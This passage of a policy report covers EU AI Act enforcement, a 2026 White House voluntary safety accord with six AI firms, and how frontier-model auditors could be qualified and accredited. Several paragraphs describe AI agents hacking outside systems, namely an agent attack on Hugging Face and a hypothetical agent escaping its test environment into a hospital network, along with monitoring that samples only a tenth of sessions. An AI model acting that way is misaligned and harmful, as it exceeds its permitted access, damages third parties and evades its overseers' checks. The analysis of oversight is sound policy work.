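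The Commission could also argue that a model doesn't have to be on sale to be covered. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* says that a model used only inside a company is generally exempt unless it is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights. A model that breaks into a platform holding other people's data may well affect their rights. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), an Apollo Research memo, had already set out four readings of the Act that would cover models used internally, along with the objections to them.

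A further clause excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption. Although Hugging Face is a real company, this clause may not cover the attack on it. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to attack Hugging Face. The exemption could therefore protect a company better after an accident than after a planned trial.

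The Commission's case is strongest if the model was an early version of a product the company later sold, and weakest if it was a pure research model. The Court of Justice may eventually have to decide. If the Court reads the exemption broadly, the EU should amend the Act, because a capable agent can harm strangers during a test just as it can after release.

### Staff and speed

The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the Commission, but some of them work on promoting European AI or supporting research rather than on enforcement. The amending law requires the office to have "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process. It also lets the office recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules for AI products, but that money comes only after a successful case, and the office needs engineers before then.

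Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after its powers began. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, had found the office very cooperative before August. The Commission still prefers to begin with technical discussions, which are cheaper than a legal case and may fix a problem sooner, although a company can also use them to gain time.

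Formal cases will probably be slow. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, so an investigation opened in January would start about six months after the disclosure. The case against X took two years from opening to fine. At the same pace, a decision on the summer's incidents would come in early 2029, when the models involved will be long out of date. A fine could still deter other companies, but it would not reduce the original danger.

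Political support could also weaken before then. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November to back full enforcement.

The AI Office can be useful before it fines anyone. It could pick one frontier model, demand the same access as the company's employees, and check whether the company's tests and containment match what it told the office. This would take far fewer people than supervising every company at once. It would also show whether the office can find and keep the experts it needs, which legislation can't guarantee.

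## The White House accord and the question of who may audit

While the EU relies on a regulator, the White House has asked AI companies to hire their own auditors. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page voluntary accord on the safety of frontier models. It calls for independent assessments but sets no penalty for skipping them and does not define who is qualified to conduct them.

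### What the companies promised

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text, which has four commitments:

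1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and use. It also ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside assessor.** An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
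4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and make sure that the company acts on them.

According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the promise about hacking follows incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) notes that the companies had already adopted or promised some of the other measures in some form.

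The design resembles the Sarbanes-Oxley Act but lacks the act's limits on what auditors may sell to clients, its inspections of auditors and its criminal penalties.

### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. In October Trump appointed a task force to oversee the government's work on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would lead it. On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

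| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

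All five deadlines were still ahead in early December, but OpenAI had already presented its four embedded assessors as fulfilling the accord, and Anthropic was paying Accenture and giving METR access. Nobody has ruled on whether any of these organizations is an "external auditor". METR and Transluce might not count as hired, since they take no payment.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". It does, because on January 1 any reporter can ask each company for its auditor's name, though the name may not reveal much. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no deadline for finishing an audit, and that the White House described the measures as commitments the companies "will aim" to meet. A company could sign a contract on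 December 31 for a two-week review of a single control, to begin whenever it likes.

The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the companies are due to hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. Each company's standards are internal.

The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) also describes the consequences of missing a deadline as unclear. One indirect penalty may come from the FTC, which can act against companies that deceive consumers and has often done so over broken privacy promises. If a company advertised an independent safety audit that never took place, the FTC could have a case. Its case would be much weaker against a company that had only aimed to get an audit and failed.

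### The case for self-policing

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the administration's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president defended working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and argued that the companies would behave because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, also quote Trump's prediction that the companies would be "policing each other."

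Speed is a good argument for this approach. If the companies keep to the timetable, all six will have auditors about three months after signing. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, and the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Companies can also revise a voluntary practice that turns out to be useless in a week, whereas New York City is still using an impact ratio written into its rules before anyone had tried it on a large scale. The accord leaves open whether its commitments will become law later, when legislators will know more about which ones work. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the companies need latitude to innovate in safety as well as in capabilities.

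In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the framework a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Companies have sometimes policed each other well. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams that include other companies' staff to inspect and grade nuclear plants. Each company knew that another accident anywhere could ruin the industry, and a bad grade could raise a plant's insurance costs. In 1988 the institute sharply criticized the management of Philadelphia Electric, whose operators had slept on duty at the Peach Bottom plant, and two of the company's top executives soon left.

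AI companies have a similar common interest, since an attack by one company's agents leads to demands for rules on all of them. But the nuclear institute had the support of a regulator, which had already shut Peach Bottom down. Most of the institute's members also had local monopolies, so they could share their safety methods without losing customers. AI companies compete for the same customers, so a company that delays a model to fix a problem may lose some of them.

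Two other experts told the Associated Press that they did not trust the approach. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned relying so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. The nuclear example suggests that they are right that a regulator is needed, but also that the regulator would benefit if the companies inspected each other.

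### What the auditor would check

The third commitment concerns whether a company's controls operate as intended, which is a narrower question than whether they are good enough. Suppose a company's monitoring software reads a tenth of its agents' sessions and alerts staff when an agent tries to leave its test environment. An auditor plants 50 such attempts in the sessions that the software reads, and the software catches 49. The auditor can honestly report that the control works as intended, because the company intended to read only a tenth of the sessions. The next month, an agent in one of the unread sessions breaks into a hospital's network, and nobody notices.

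The first commitment requires "robust" controls, so someone should ask whether a tenth is enough, but the accord's wording doesn't require the outsider to ask.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a poor system of outside assessment could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. CDT cites New York City's hiring law as an example of rules too narrow in scope to change much.

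Three problems are possible under the accord. An auditor who checked only the monitoring software would miss the unread sessions. The accord names cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to computers as dangers, so an auditor could leave out discrimination or bad medical advice, which may affect more people today. After an accident, a company could use a favourable report on its controls to argue in court that it had been careful.

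A broader scope would help only if the assessor could answer the harder question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), stresses that it is difficult to build tests that measure what assessors want to measure, and that there is little agreement about the main risks. An auditor who isn't sure whether a tenth is enough should report that uncertainty, along with the evidence on both sides.

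### Who could do the work

Five kinds of organization could act as the outside assessor:

| Candidate | Expertise | Independence | Staff | Handling of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting and security-assurance firms | Strong on controls and records, weaker on how models behave | Professional rules, but the client usually pays | Plentiful | Long experience with clients' confidential data |
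| Nonprofit evaluators | Strong on how models behave | Some refuse payment, but many have social ties to the companies | Scarce | Improving; attackers reached some of METR's systems in 2026 |
| Academics | Deep but often narrow | Some have secure jobs, but companies fund much research | Many, mostly part-time | Universities are built for openness |
| Consultancies | Strong on large computer projects | Often sell or use the companies' products | Plentiful | Experienced |
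| Government institutes | Strong, including classified knowledge of weapons | No client to please, but exposed to politics | Scarce | Security clearances and secure buildings |

None of them is strong in every column. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that audits computer security and AI. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Desai (2026) argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence. She thinks neither background alone qualifies a person to assess every part of an AI system.

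A joint team is the sensible choice of auditor. Financial auditors already hire actuaries to check a pension fund's debts, and still take responsibility for the opinion they sign. An assurance firm could work in the same way with AI specialists from a nonprofit or a university. The firm's staff would check whether the monitoring software had run every day and whether managers had read the alerts. The specialists would try to get an agent past the software and judge whether reading a tenth of the sessions was enough. The audit report should name the specialists and include any disagreement between them and the firm.

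Desai describes an early product of this kind. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI agents, now offer a combined assessment. An accountant examines how a company protects its customers' data, and testers test its AI agents every quarter. The assessment is designed for businesses that sell AI agents and won't reveal a secret training run, but it shows that the two professions can work together.

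Consultancies are the hardest to use, because many earn money when AI sells well. They could supply staff for routine work, such as reading thousands of records, if someone without that financial interest wrote the conclusions. Government institutes would be most useful for tests that need classified knowledge. An assessor of biological risks may need to know which steps in making a weapon are hardest, and a government has good reason not to share that with an accounting firm.

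### What Schellman's chief executive wants

Desai supports the accord but thinks it has a serious gap, because it has no rules on who may assess, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise and announce that they had passed an independent assessment, even if the assessments differed greatly in quality. One might have hired a firm that had helped design its controls and agreed with it on a narrow scope, while the other gave a team with no such ties access to everything.

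She proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties before the work starts, published methods, and an independent review of the assessors' quality. Reports should also state what the assessor left out.

Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so stricter rules on qualifications would probably bring it customers and might exclude nonprofits that have no accreditation. This is a reason to be careful about the qualifications, especially if they are mainly certificates that firms like Schellman already hold. It doesn't weaken the rest of the argument, since anyone can check that the accord lacks the definitions. The nonprofits and researchers behind the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asked for similar disclosures, and they have no audits to sell.

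### How accreditation works

Accreditation is formal recognition by a separate body that an assessor is competent and impartial. Suppose a firm with 12 employees wants recognition for testing whether models can break into computer networks. It applies to an accreditation body and states its scope, the exact kind of work the recognition should cover. The body's experts read the firm's procedures, check its staff's skills, ask who pays it, and watch it carry out a real test. They might find that nobody reviews the testers' conclusions before the firm sends them to a client. Once the firm fixes this, the body accredits it for this kind of testing only. The experts return regularly, and the body can suspend a firm whose work gets worse.

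International standards specify what accreditors should look for. ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing laboratories, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers firms that certify how other organizations manage themselves. A separate standard covers accreditors themselves, and accreditors from other countries check whether they meet it.

The scope of an accreditation is easy to overlook. A firm can already be accredited to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Such a certificate shows that a company has assigned responsibilities, reviews its risks and keeps records, but not that anyone has tested what its models can do. A developer that hired an auditor with only this accreditation could truthfully call the auditor accredited, and most readers would assume that the accreditation covered more than it does.

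An accreditor also can't tell just from reading an assessor's procedures whether the assessor can find a hidden flaw. Laboratory accreditors address a similar problem by having labs analyse samples whose contents the test organizer already knows. For AI, an accreditor could train a model to misbehave in a particular way and ask each applicant to find out how. Anthropic tried something like this in 2025, when it gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. Three teams found the objective, and the fourth, which could use the model only through an API, did not. A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one, so a pass would show only basic competence, but a firm that repeatedly failed should not audit frontier models.

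Even an officially recognized auditor can miss fraud. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified the quality management of PIP, a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010 on a visit of their own. Accreditation should therefore require AI auditors to make some unannounced checks.

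### Who could grant it

No official body accredits assessors specifically for frontier models, but several could. The ANSI National Accreditation Board, a private nonprofit, already accredits certifiers and laboratories in many industries. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, also accredits laboratories through its own programme and houses CAISI, which tests frontier models.

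The two approaches can be combined. Cloud companies that want to sell to the federal government have long hired outside security assessors. A private accreditor checks the assessors' competence, and the government decides which assessors to recognize. For AI, NIST could write the requirements, CAISI could supply models with planted flaws, and private accreditors could do the visits. This would be quicker than creating a new agency and would need few federal staff.

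The industry is the least suitable candidate to draft the qualifications for auditors. Faisal reports that the task force will now communicate with the six companies through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that argues for narrower assessments. This is convenient for arranging meetings, but if the Forum also drafted the qualifications, the companies would be deciding who was fit to audit them.

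Strict requirements would also make a shortage worse. If an accreditor demanded five years' experience of testing frontier models, almost nobody would qualify, because the field is young. Provisional accreditation would be a better start. A new firm could work under an experienced one for its first few audits, and the accreditor could recheck part of its work.

### Laws and bills on outside assessors

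American proposals differ in the role they give outside assessors. The CDT lists audits of particular uses of AI, recognized organizations that certify models, a single independent testing body, government approval before release, and evaluators inside companies.

The laws that Illinois and California passed in 2026 use different parts of this list, and each would work better with the other. Illinois's compulsory audits would be worth more if somebody had checked the auditors, and few organizations will apply for California's recognition unless it brings them work. (In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made yearly audits compulsory there too.)

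Congress has older bills to draw on. The VET AI Act, which Senator John Hickenlooper first introduced in 2024, would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside assessors and set up a committee to recommend qualifications for them. This would address the gap Desai describes. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy before releasing their most advanced models.

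The White House has proposed legislation that would create no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, sees the White House accord as a sign that the country will stick to self-regulation.

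| Measure | Effect on outside assessment | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Requires yearly audits of large frontier developers | Passed; audits start in 2028 |
| California law | Lets verification organizations apply for state recognition | Passed; developers need not use them |
| VET AI Act | Would produce federal guidelines and recommended qualifications | Not passed |
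| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Would require federal testing before release | Not passed |
| White House framework | Would override state AI laws and create no new regulator | Proposal only |

Federal bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, three days after the accord's first deadline. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce them, but may find more support in the industry than before. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for qualified outside assessors and, for the most advanced models, mandatory government testing before release. Microsoft has an interest in rules that also bind its competitors, but it is asking for much more than the accord's signatories promised.

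If a federal law overrode the states' laws before 2028, it could cancel Illinois's audits before the first one took place. Unless Congress replaced them with its own requirement, a frontier developer's duty to hire an auditor would then depend on the accord, which any of the six companies can abandon without penalty.
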